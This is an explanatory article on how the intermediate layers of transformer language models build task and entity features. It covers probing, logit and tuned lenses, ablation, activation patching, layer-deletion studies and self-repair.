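# How the Intermediate Layers of Language Models Refine Task and Entity Features

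## Layers, features, and the two ways of testing for them

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Most current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similarly built steps, called layers, before making a prediction. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model still widely used in this kind of research, has 48 layers, and its successor GPT-3 has 96. The first layer receives little more than the identity of each token, and the last must produce a prediction. It is less obvious what the layers in between do, because training scores only the final output and does not directly constrain the states in between. One popular answer is that the intermediate layers, those between the first few and the last few, build up a description of the things the text mentions and the task it sets, layer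 by layer.

### From tokens to a prediction

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, work with the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which a capable model completes with "German". The model first cuts the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector for each, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Every layer then changes every token's vector by adding to it. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, the rule is

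$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where *i* is the token's position, *ℓ* is the layer, *a* is the output of the layer's attention sublayer and *m* the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer. In words: new state = old state + attention output + MLP output. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps, as most papers do.)

The attention sublayer is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over that token and, in the models discussed here, only the ones before it. It then adds a weighted mixture of the contents of their vectors to the token's own vector. The vector at "Merkel" can therefore include information from both parts of the name, but the vector at "Angela" cannot include anything from "Merkel". This is why experimenters usually look at the last token of a name to find what a model has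 retrieved about the person. The MLP applies the same small network to each token's vector separately. So for the model to output "German" after "is", some attention sublayer has to carry information about Merkel from the name to the end of the prompt.

In GPT-2, the MLP runs after the attention sublayer and receives the attention output as part of its input. In GPT-J and the Pythia models, which are also common in this literature, the two sublayers run in parallel from the same starting state. A computation that needs attention first and an MLP second can therefore fit into one layer of GPT-2 but takes two layers of GPT-J, which is one reason to be careful when comparing layers by number across models.

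*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that all layers use but that does no processing itself. Because each layer only adds to the stream, whatever layer 3 contributes is still there at layer 30 unless a layer in between cancels it by adding its negative. Layer 30 can therefore use what layer 3 added even if the layers between them didn't.

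After the last layer, *L*, the model multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, to give every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: $p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U x_i^{L})$.

### Two kinds of feature

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, often as a direction in the residual stream. The further the state lies along that direction, the more strongly the property holds. An entity feature is a property of a named thing. For "Angela Merkel", possible features include her mother tongue, country and profession. The prompt doesn't state these, so the model has to supply them from its parameters.

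A task feature concerns what the context calls for. For the prompt "hot → cold, big →", a good continuation is "small". The example pair implies the instruction "give the antonym" without stating it, and the model has to represent that instruction in some form to apply it to "big". The Merkel prompt involves both kinds of feature, since "mother tongue of" specifies which of her attributes the answer should be.

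### The claim and its rivals

The claim under test comes from *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024, revised 2025). They propose that after the first few layers have assembled tokens into words and names, the next ones carry out an "iterative refinement of task and entity-specific features", and that layers convert those features into a prediction only from about the middle of the model. They call this refinement stage feature engineering, the second of their four stages. One alternative is the older idea of iterative inference, which *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) defines as each layer making an incremental update to a latent prediction of the next token. On that view, layers at every depth refine the prediction itself. Another possibility is that a few specialised attention heads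 (the parallel units of an attention sublayer) or neurons write each feature more or less at once, and the remaining layers leave it in the stream. A third is that the middle layers may be largely redundant, each doing roughly what its neighbours do, so that it hardly matters which of them runs.

The four pictures overlap. Lad and colleagues accept that their stages have fuzzy boundaries, and they use redundancy to explain why models still work when damaged. But the pictures predict different things. If there is a separate feature stage, features must become easier to find while the next-token guess stays poor. Under iterative inference, the guess should improve from early on. If specialized components produce the features, removing the right one should destroy a feature, and removing others should do little. Redundancy predicts that no single removal does much, but so does a gradual process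 in which each layer contributes a small share. Removing layers one by one is not enough to tell these two apart.

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) had already asked this question about an image classifier with the same additive design as language models. They asked whether successive layers repeat the same operation, refining the representation slightly each time, or whether the representation changes in some more fundamental way.

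### Readable, necessary, sufficient

Someone who says that layer 15 "has" the fact that Merkel's mother tongue is German might mean that an outside observer could recover the fact from the state at that layer. They might also mean that the model's answer depends on something at that layer, so that removing it makes the answer wrong. Or they might mean that the state at that layer is enough for the rest of the model to produce "German", even in a run that started from someone else's name.

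Readability, necessity and sufficiency don't imply one another. The state at "Merkel" may well encode how many letters the name has, and that count could be readable even if it had no effect on the model's answer about her mother tongue. A component that joins "Angela" to "Merkel" could be necessary without being sufficient, because later layers still have to retrieve the fact. If two layers each supply the same fact, either may be sufficient without being necessary. Much of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from comparing different kinds of results.

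Researchers test for features in two ways. Probes and the logit lens read a model's internal state without changing it, so they give evidence about what information can be read from that state. Ablation and activation patching change the state and measure the effect on the output, which gives evidence about what is necessary or sufficient to produce it. Patchscopes combines elements of both by inserting a state into a separate run of the model to read what the state encodes.

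### Reading a state

The linear probe goes back to Alain and Bengio, who compare it to a thermometer that one can put into a network at many places at once. The experimenter freezes the model, runs it on many inputs whose property of interest is known, and saves the state $h_\ell$ at one layer. Then comes a simple classifier trained on those states alone:

$$f_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell + b)$$

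Training adjusts only the probe's matrix *W* and vector *b*. For a numerical property, such as a city's latitude, the probe is a linear regression. Researchers measure the probe's accuracy on inputs that were not in its training data. They repeat the training and testing at every layer to plot accuracy against depth.

The probe is restricted to a linear classifier so that it measures something like how easy information is to use. Processing cannot add information about the input, a fact known as the data processing inequality, so the states of a deep layer, taken over all positions together, cannot contain more about the text than the text did. (A single position can gain information, because attention brings it in from others.) But processing can make information easier to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the file's raw bytes. The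 bytes contain at least as much information, but a person can recognize the lion quickly only from the picture. A sufficiently powerful probe would not measure this difference, since it could learn for itself that the name "Angela Merkel" goes with German and would then succeed on the very first layer.

Even a linear probe can memorise to some extent. Hewitt and Liang check for this by training a second probe on random labels, which it can only get right by memorising, and subtracting its accuracy from the real probe's. They call the difference selectivity. Belinkov (2021), who describes this check in *Probing Classifiers*, also raises a more basic objection that the check does not address. Because the experimenter trains the probe separately from the model, the probe's success shows that the model's state correlates with a property, but not whether the model uses that property.

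The logit lens needs no training. Starting from the state at layer *ℓ*, the final state is $x^{\ell}$ plus everything the later layers add. The logit lens sets all those later additions to zero and applies the model's own output step straight away:

$$p_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x_i^{\ell}))$$

LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling before output. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as if the model had stopped at layer *ℓ*. These probabilities show which next token the state already makes most likely.

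Half of the claim that there is a separate feature stage is that the middle layers make little progress towards a prediction. The logit lens is the natural way to check this, but it may miss predictions that are already there. It treats the later layers as adding nothing, whereas Belrose and colleagues point out that they may add something on average whatever the input. They also point out that a model can represent the same thing along different directions at different depths, so a prediction could be present at layer 12 but undetectable with a matrix made for the last layer. Their tuned lens therefore fits a correction for each layer, replacing $x^{\ell}$ with $A_\ell x^{\ell} + b_\ell$ before the output step, with $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ trained to match the model's final prediction. It can recover more than the logit lens but, unlike the logit lens, it has to be trained.

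Both lenses only give next-token probabilities, which is a narrow window on a state that may hold a dozen facts about a person. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, let the model put the state into words. Run the model on a source prompt that contains "Angela Merkel" and save the state $h_i^{\ell}$ at the end of her name. Then run it on a different target prompt, say "Tell me facts about X", and when the computation reaches a chosen layer $\ell^*$, overwrite the state at X:

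$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

Here $i^*$ is the position of X, and *f* can be the identity, which makes a plain copy. The model then continues as usual, and the experimenter reads its output. Another target prompt, such as "The capital of X is", can be used to get one specific attribute of a country. The logit lens is a special case in which the target is the last layer.

The weakness of Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge, is that the layers after the insertion can add information of their own. If the generated text mentions German politics, the inserted state was good enough to identify Merkel. But it is unclear whether that state already contained the political information or only enough of her name for later layers to retrieve it. A successful result is therefore better evidence that the state is sufficient, given the layers that follow, than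 that the information is readable from the state itself.

### Changing a state: ablation

To ablate a component is to replace its output with a value that tells later layers nothing about the current input, and to measure how much worse the model gets. The component can be a neuron, an attention head, a sublayer or a whole layer. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the damage as

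$$\Delta = P(M^{\setminus A}) - P(M)$$

where *M* is the model, $M^{\setminus A}$ is the same model without component *A*, and *P* is a measure of error, such as how far the output probabilities move from those of the intact model. Zero ablation puts 0 in place of the component's output *A*(*x*). Mean ablation puts in the average, $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$, over a reference set of inputs *X′*. Either way, a large Δ suggests that the model needs the component for these inputs.

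Zeroing is simple, and applied to a whole layer it reduces the update rule to $x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1}$, as if the layer were not there. But zero may be far from a component's usual output. Suppose a component always adds between 9 and 11 along some direction, depending on the input. The information is in the variation around 10, but later layers were trained with that 10 always present. Zero ablation removes both, so later layers receive a state unlike any they met in training, and their output may be poor for that reason alone. Li and Janson call the loss of information about the input deletion, and they use spoofing for the effect of a replacement value that itself misleads later computation. Only deletion reflects what the component contributed. The problem can also spread, because all components share one stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models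 for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that zeroing a component irrelevant to a task can still disrupt later ones that matter for it.

Mean ablation would leave the 10 in place and remove only the variation, so it usually keeps the model closer to its normal states. But if a component's output is always either 0 or 20, the average of 10 is a value the later layers never otherwise receive. The choice of reference set also matters because, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, mean ablation removes information that varies across that set and preserves whatever is constant. A test for a task feature therefore needs a reference set that mixes tasks. The mean over a hundred antonym prompts would still encode "give the antonym", so the ablation would leave the task feature intact.

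A large Δ can also be uninformative. Li and Subramani (2026) observe in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that a component may be critical for one task only because it is critical for every task. They therefore add a specificity test, which compares the damage to a task from removing its own critical components with the damage from removing components that matter for other tasks. A small Δ can understate a component's importance, because later components sometimes compensate for its removal.

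### Changing a state: activation patching

Activation patching replaces a state with one from another run of the same model, so the replacement is at least something the model produces of its own accord. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. With the prompts that Hochman and colleagues use, they would go like this:

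1. The clean run. Give the model "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and save its internal states.
2. The corrupted run. Give it "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", for which the answer is "English", and record the output.
3. The patched run. Give it the Bill Gates prompt again, but overwrite one state, for instance the residual stream at the name in layer 15, with the saved one from the Merkel run.

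If the third run produces "German", the state that moved across was enough to change the answer. To put a number on it, take the difference between two logits, $LD = \mathrm{logit}(\text{German}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{English})$, in each run and compute

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. If the difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75.

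Some experiments corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the name's vectors instead of substituting another name. Zhang and Nanda advise against this because noise, like zero ablation, can push the model into states it doesn't normally enter.

The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the version above denoising, since it puts a clean state into a corrupted run. It tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising puts a Bill Gates state into the Merkel run and tests whether the original state was necessary. The two methods can give different results. Suppose two components feed a third. If the third needs both, corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back, so only noising finds them. If the third needs just one of the two, restoring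 either brings the answer back, but corrupting only one changes nothing, so only denoising finds them. Redundant layers are an example of the second case, so an experimenter who only ever ablates or noises single layers could conclude that none of them matters.

Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. Patching between a prompt about Merkel and one about Gates can show where the model distinguishes the two people, but it will miss whatever represents "the answer is a language", because both prompts call for a language. To test for a task feature, the two prompts need the same query but different examples. One such pair is "hot → cold, big →", which calls for an opposite, and "hot → hot, big →", which calls for a copy.

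The meaning of a successful patch also depends on what the experimenter copies. The output of one MLP is a single layer's contribution, while the residual stream at layer 15 is the sum of everything that 15 layers have added at that position. A successful patch of the residual stream there does not show that layer 15 itself did anything. To test that, the experimenter has to check whether the effect grows from layer 14 to layer 15. The patch also does not show that the model has finished refining the information by layer 15, since the patched state still goes through all the remaining layers. Hochman and colleagues test this more strictly by holding the state at the name fixed from one layer onward, so that later layers can still use it but can no longer improve it.

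## Deleting and swapping whole layers

Ablation and patching usually target one component and one behaviour, such as the recall of Merkel's mother tongue. Lad and colleagues instead removed or reordered whole layers and measured how much the model's predictions on ordinary text changed. They developed their four-stage hypothesis from these results, so part of the case for a separate feature stage depends on what can be inferred when a model keeps working without one of its layers.

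### The two interventions

To delete a layer, they zero-ablated the whole block. To swap layers, they ran two neighbours in reverse order, as in 1-2-4-3-5. Write $c_\ell(x)$ for everything that layer *ℓ* adds when it receives the state *x*. Layers 3 and 4 normally turn *x* into

$$x + c_3(x) + c_4(x + c_3(x))$$

and after a swap they turn it into

$$x + c_4(x) + c_3(x + c_4(x))$$

Each layer adds a vector to the sum in both the original and swapped orders, but swapping layers 3 and 4 changes the input from which each computes its vector. If each would add the same vector whether or not the other had already run, the two sums are equal and the swap does no harm. Swapping therefore tests how much two neighbouring layers depend on each other's output, while deletion tests whether the model works without a layer.

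The 2025 revision covers 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Microsoft's Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5), with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers. Lad and colleagues report the deletion and swap results for the four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They used a million tokens of random sequences from the Pile, the public collection Pythia was trained on.

They used two main measures. One is the share of positions at which the altered model's top-ranked next token is the same as the intact model's. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' output distributions *P* and *Q*:

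$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It can detect damage that leaves the top-ranked token unchanged. Suppose the intact model gives "German" a probability of 0.9 and "English" 0.1, and the altered model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. "German" still ranks first, so the agreement measure shows no change, but the KL divergence is about 0.23.

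### What survived

The altered models kept 72–95% of their original top-ranked predictions without any retraining. That range must exclude the first layer, because deleting it or swapping it with the second was catastrophic in every model. The output spread over a great many tokens instead of collapsing onto one. Lad and colleagues conclude that the first layer is an extension of the initial vector lookup, and that without it the rest of the network receives states unlike those it normally processes. Swapping the last two layers was similarly destructive in some models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

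The models tolerated both deletions and swaps well in the middle layers, where swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. Three standard tests of language ability and reasoning showed a similar trend. Lad and colleagues take the mild effect of swaps as a sign that some operations in a forward pass are commutative, meaning their order doesn't matter, though they say this needs further experiments.

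This result is slightly at odds with the word "refinement". If layer 21 refined something that layer 20 had just built, running layer 21 first should hurt performance. A swap that does little harm is easier to explain if the two layers add unrelated things, or if they carry out nearly the same small step, since two equal steps lead to the same place in either order.

An experiment in the paper's appendix helps to choose between these readings. Lad and colleagues recorded what each sublayer adds to the residual stream after a swap in Pythia 1.4B (24 layers) and GPT-2 XL (48 layers), and compared its direction with what various sublayers add in the intact model. In the region they assign to feature engineering, the output of an MLP moved one place earlier is more like that of the MLP it displaced than like its own usual output. An MLP's output there seems to depend more on the state it receives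 than on which of the two neighbours it is, as would be expected if neighbouring layers were taking successive steps of a shared process. This similarity is stronger in Pythia than in GPT-2. It drops sharply about halfway through both models, and from there on each MLP's output is nearly unrelated to its neighbour's but stays close to what the same MLP produces in its normal place. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the kind of work being done changes at mid-depth, though it does not identify what the earlier MLPs compute.

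Lad and colleagues also compared the layers' states using centered kernel alignment (CKA). In its simplest form, one stacks the states that layer *a* produces for many inputs into a matrix *X*, does the same for layer *b* to get *Y*, centers both, and computes

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^{\top} Y \rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert}$$

The score is 1 if the two layers arrange the inputs in the same way, up to rotation and overall scale, and near 0 if the arrangements have nothing in common. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, a plot of the scores for every pair of layers shows blocks of adjacent layers that resemble each other more than they resemble layers outside the block. Lad and colleagues interpret these blocks as stages.

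Some of this resemblance would exist whatever the layers did, because the state after layer 21 is the state after layer 20 plus one more contribution. The edges of the blocks are more informative than the blocks themselves, because they mark depths at which the arrangement changes faster than usual. A high CKA score between two layers doesn't rule out refinement between them, since a feature that occupies one direction out of thousands could become much cleaner without changing the score noticeably.

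### The four stages

From these results, together with probes, neuron counts and earlier literature, Lad and colleagues propose that inference passes through four stages.

| Stage | Proposed work | Claimed signature |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join tokens into words and names | Severe damage from deletion or swapping; heavy use of attention |
| Feature engineering | Build features that depend on the context | Little progress towards the next token, while probing accuracy and "patching importance" rise |
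| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into plausible next tokens | Prediction neurons appear and the output distribution starts to narrow |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features that only add noise to the prediction | Suppression neurons appear, MLP outputs grow and the distribution narrows further |

As evidence for detokenization, they show that attention falls mostly on nearby tokens in early layers and spreads out with depth. They also identify heads that assemble words. They compared 16-token sequences whose last four tokens made up a single word with control sequences whose last four did not. Head 5 in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B moved information from the earlier pieces of the word to its final token, but showed no such pattern on the control sequences.

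Prediction neurons are MLP neurons whose output, passed through the unembedding matrix, strongly raises the scores of a small set of tokens, while suppression neurons strongly lower them. Prediction neurons appear from around the middle of the models and are densest at about 85% of the depth, after which suppression neurons become more common. To test whether these neurons work in groups, Lad and colleagues trained probes on 32 of these neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". A probe that combined several neurons outperformed probes on single neurons, and sometimes the model's own top-ranked prediction. Part of the evidence for the final stage comes from a test that runs blocks of layers twice.

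The hypothesis changed somewhat between versions of the paper. In the 2024 workshop version, Lad and colleagues proposed "four universal stages of inference" based on eight models, and the abstract reported that models with more layers were more robust. The abstract of the June 2025 revision drops both the word "universal" and the claim about deeper models. Jin Hwa Lee joined as an author and contributed the CKA comparison, the benchmark tests, the layer-repetition test and a probe for word meaning. When Lad, Lee and colleagues (2025) published the paper at NeurIPS as *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, they renamed the last stage "residual calibration" and called the scheme a "hypothesis", where the revision's abstract had said "framework". "Calibration" is a looser term because it doesn't imply that the final layers always make the prediction more confident. The description of feature engineering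 as iterative refinement of task and entity features stayed the same.

### What a surviving prediction can show

Deletion locates detokenization fairly well, since removing the first layer ruins the computation in every later layer. It is much less useful for locating feature engineering. Removing middle layers mostly does little harm, though one would expect it to hurt if those layers build the features on which the answer depends. Robustness to deletion also doesn't separate feature engineering from prediction ensembling, because Lad and colleagues report high robustness in the ensembling region too, which they explain there by overlapping pathways that lead to the same output.

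So the case for the feature stage has to come from its other signatures. "Patching importance" appears in the paper's table of stages, but Lad and colleagues ran no patching experiment. They cite earlier work on model editing, which suggests that MLPs in the middle layers store facts, and earlier probes for sentiment, truth and time. Their own evidence that features become readable is the word-meaning probe, whose accuracy peaks near the middle. Word meaning in context is a reasonable example of a semantic feature, but the paper doesn't measure either kind of feature in the stage's definition, facts about named entities or representations of the task.

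Deletion has a further limitation, which a small example makes clear. Suppose that the model will answer "German" as long as the state at some position reaches at least 3 along a "German" direction, and that the layers could supply the feature in one of three ways. In the first, layers 10 and 14 both always add 4. In the second, layer 10 adds 4, and layer 14 adds 4 only if it finds nothing there. In the third, eight layers, 10 and 14 among them, add 1 each. The total then comes to:

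| | Intact | Without layer 10 | Without layer 14 | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers always add 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Layer 14 is a backup | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Eight layers add 1 each | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Removing either layer alone leaves the total above 3 in every row, so the answer doesn't change. Removing both destroys the feature in the first two rows. In the third, the answer changes only once six of the eight layers are gone. Only removing several layers together distinguishes redundancy from gradual build-up. Lad and colleagues deleted single layers, so their result is compatible with all three rows.

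This result is also compatible with middle layers that do no refining. An average over random text can obscure that a layer is essential for a few tokens, such as those that complete a fact.

### Self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something like the backup case in the table in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts of the type "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and compared two measures of how much a layer matters. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's preferred answer, with every other component held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when one ablates the layer and lets all later layers respond. They ablated a layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, 15 of them for each case.

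For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, because later layers compensated when an earlier one was missing. This was unexpected, since ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that use it. The compensation is called the "Hydra effect", after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. When the attention sublayer at layer 18 was ablated, for example, the attention sublayer at layer 20 contributed substantially more to the answer than in the intact model, while other attention sublayers hardly changed.

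Late MLPs accounted for another part of the compensation. In the intact model, many of them lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lower it less when an attention sublayer that promotes the answer is missing. At middle layers, this reduced suppression and the extra contribution from attention together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The direct effect and the compensation were most closely related at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the compensation there came from MLPs suppressing the answer less, and no other layer took over the missing layer's function.

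The Chinchilla model shows this behaviour even though it was trained without dropout, which people had suspected was the cause. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that components may occasionally fail during training even without dropout, which would make robustness useful.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same thing at a finer scale and on ordinary text. They ablated single attention heads in models of several families, measuring each head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the Pile. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. Take a head that directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit. If ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components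 have made up for 0.3:

$$-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$$

Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely. For the same head, it could be almost zero on one token and exceed the head's original contribution on another, in which case the model did better without the head.

Some of what looks like repair turned out to involve no other layer at all. Before the unembedding, LayerNorm divides the state by a factor *S* that is proportional to its length. Removing a head tends to shorten the state, so the model divides by a smaller factor *S′*, and every logit that remains grows a little. For a head whose output goes only to the final state, Rushing and Nanda derive

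$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

where *DE* is the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct token's logit was 15, *S/S′* is 1.02, and the head's direct contribution of 0.5 disappears. The first term is +0.30 and the second −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale has made up for more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling. In one head that they examined closely, zero ablation shrank the scaling factor on every token where the head mattered most. Lad and colleagues also used zero ablation, on whole layers, so a similar effect may have helped their models along.

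Lad and colleagues cite self-repair as a possible reason why the middle layers tolerate deletion. This removes one objection to the feature-stage hypothesis, because a layer could contribute to a feature and still be dispensable. But both self-repair studies measured the repair of a logit, and McGrath and colleagues list whether there is a Hydra effect for features as an open question. They also found that ablating early layers has a large total effect but almost no direct effect, so the method reveals little about the depths at which features would begin to form. Rushing and Nanda see self-repair as tentative support for iterative inference. If each layer nudges the prediction towards a target, a later layer that receives a worse prediction will nudge it further.

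A related effect appears in intact models, where adjacent layers often partly cancel each other. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream for the same token, on about 100,000 tokens of text. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), adjacent layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. If the two vectors are equally long, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first added. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity of two random vectors is almost never that far from 0. Layers further apart showed no such opposition.

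The cancellation was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, which include all the layers that Lad and colleagues assign to feature engineering. It was more frequent on tokens whose meaning depends on the surrounding text, such as numbers, dates and punctuation, and became more frequent as the context grew. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution also changed the next layer's correction. The next layer cancelled some directions one for one and reinforced a smaller set. Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as "propose-and-reject", in which a layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones.

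If they are right, refinement includes a good deal of deletion, and a feature that a probe finds at layer 12 may be partly gone by layer 13. Deleting a single layer would also look less harmful than it should, because the next layer would have cancelled some of the removed material anyway. This can't explain the GPT-2 results, however, because GPT-2 and Phi are the two families, of the seven they studied, in which Patrawala and colleagues didn't find the effect. They didn't study Pythia, the other family in the deletion tests.

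### When the prediction forms

Lad and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer to check how far the prediction had formed. They computed the entropy of each resulting distribution, which measures how widely it spreads over the vocabulary. The entropy stayed high through the early and middle layers and then fell steadily from about the midpoint. The KL divergence between each layer's distribution and the final one followed the same pattern.

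Lad and colleagues seem to contradict this in one sentence, where they write that in the early and middle layers "entropy remains high and KL divergence low". A low divergence would mean that those layers' predictions already resemble the final output, which is the opposite of what they argue in the section. "Low" is almost certainly a slip for "high". They plot the divergence on scales that run up to 8 or 10, and in their account of prediction ensembling they describe a steady decline that begins around the middle layers, which could not happen if the divergence were already near zero.

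The logit lens can miss predictions that a layer encodes in directions specific to that layer, so the result needs to be checked with a better tool. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026; first posted in October 2025) provides such a check. It applies the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B, which Lad and colleagues had also studied, and to Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. All of these models except GPT-2 XL have 32 layers. The models read Wikipedia passages cut off at random points, and Gupta and colleagues recorded each layer's top-ranked token.

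The ten most frequent tokens in the corpus made up more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, but only about a third of the model's final predictions. In deeper layers, rarer and more fitting tokens replaced the common ones. By the final layer, about 80% of the first layer's common-token predictions had changed, as had nearly all of its rare-token predictions. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine".

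A top ranking for "the" at layer 1 is weak evidence of progress towards any particular continuation because, as Gupta and colleagues explain, a frequent token is the best guess for a system with no information about the context. The result therefore supports iterative inference less than it first appears to, even though there is a prediction from the start and later layers improve it. The tuned lens could also introduce a bias, since it is trained to match the final output, which favours common tokens when a state carries little information. Gupta and colleagues tested for this by training a lens in which the most frequent token counted a thousand times less in the updates, and that token still dominated the early layers. A simple training artefact is therefore unlikely, but the test doesn't show that the model itself uses the guess.

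Their results for different kinds of words fit less well with a single boundary at mid-depth. When the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first reached the top rank at around layer 5 of 32 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. This also limits what the 72–95% survival rate shows. Many predictions in ordinary text are short, common words, so a model could lose much of its factual knowledge and still agree with the intact model on most tokens.

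In a second experiment, the models answered questions with a fixed set of options after seeing four worked examples. In the first half of the layers, the valid options, such as A, B, C and D for exam questions, rose to the top ranks. The models chose among them in the second half. Gupta and colleagues supported this with patching. They took the state at the answer position while the model was judging whether a review was positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering an exam question. The model still answered with one of the four letters when they inserted the state at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it at a layer past the transition.

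By about the middle of the model, then, the state at the answer position is enough to determine what kind of answer the model gives, which looks like a task feature. But the feature appeared as a change in the ranking of next tokens, in layers that are supposed to make little progress towards a prediction. Both findings can be true, because entropy may barely change when a token climbs from ten-thousandth place to fourth if its probability remains small and the distribution stays spread out. In this case the model seems to build the feature and begin the prediction in the same layers.

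For facts, the timing is closer to what Lad and colleagues propose. On questions with single-token answers, the correct token first became the top prediction at about layer 15 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 of 32 in Llama 3 8B. Longer answers needed more layers for the first token, then fewer for each token after it. In three-token answers, Pythia-6.9B reached the first token at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. These figures cover only questions that the models answered correctly. They measure when the answer appears at the end of the prompt, and the model may have assembled the underlying fact at the position of the name some layers earlier.

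## Reading word meaning, place and date from each layer

A linear probe can test for a fact such as a place or date directly in the model's states at the name, before the model has formed an answer. If intermediate layers refine features, a probe trained on the states at layer 12 should be more accurate than one trained on those at layer 4. Much of the case for a feature stage rests on curves of probe accuracy that rise across these layers, so it matters what can cause the rise.

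### Word meaning

Lad and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer on the Word-in-Context (WiC) task, which asks whether a word shared by two sentences means the same thing in both. For "the river bank" and "the robbed bank", the answer is no. The probe's input is the model's state at the shared word. In all the models they tested, accuracy rises gradually through the early layers, peaks around the middle and then declines. Around the peak, the logit lens still gives a widely spread distribution, which they take as a sign that the model has the word's meaning but hasn't yet used it for a prediction.

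Accuracy would rise at first in any model that takes context into account. Before the first layer, "bank" has the same vector in both sentences apart from its position, so no probe could tell the two meanings apart until attention brings in information from "river" or "robbed". (In "the bank of the river", the clue comes after "bank", so the state at "bank" never contains anything about the river.) The position of the peak and the later decline are more informative, since accuracy could have levelled off after a few layers instead.

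### Places and dates

Lad and colleagues write that earlier probing studies typically found the same rise, peak and decline. But one study they cite, Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), found that the location and date of named things became steadily easier to read through the first half of the layers and then stayed about as easy to read.

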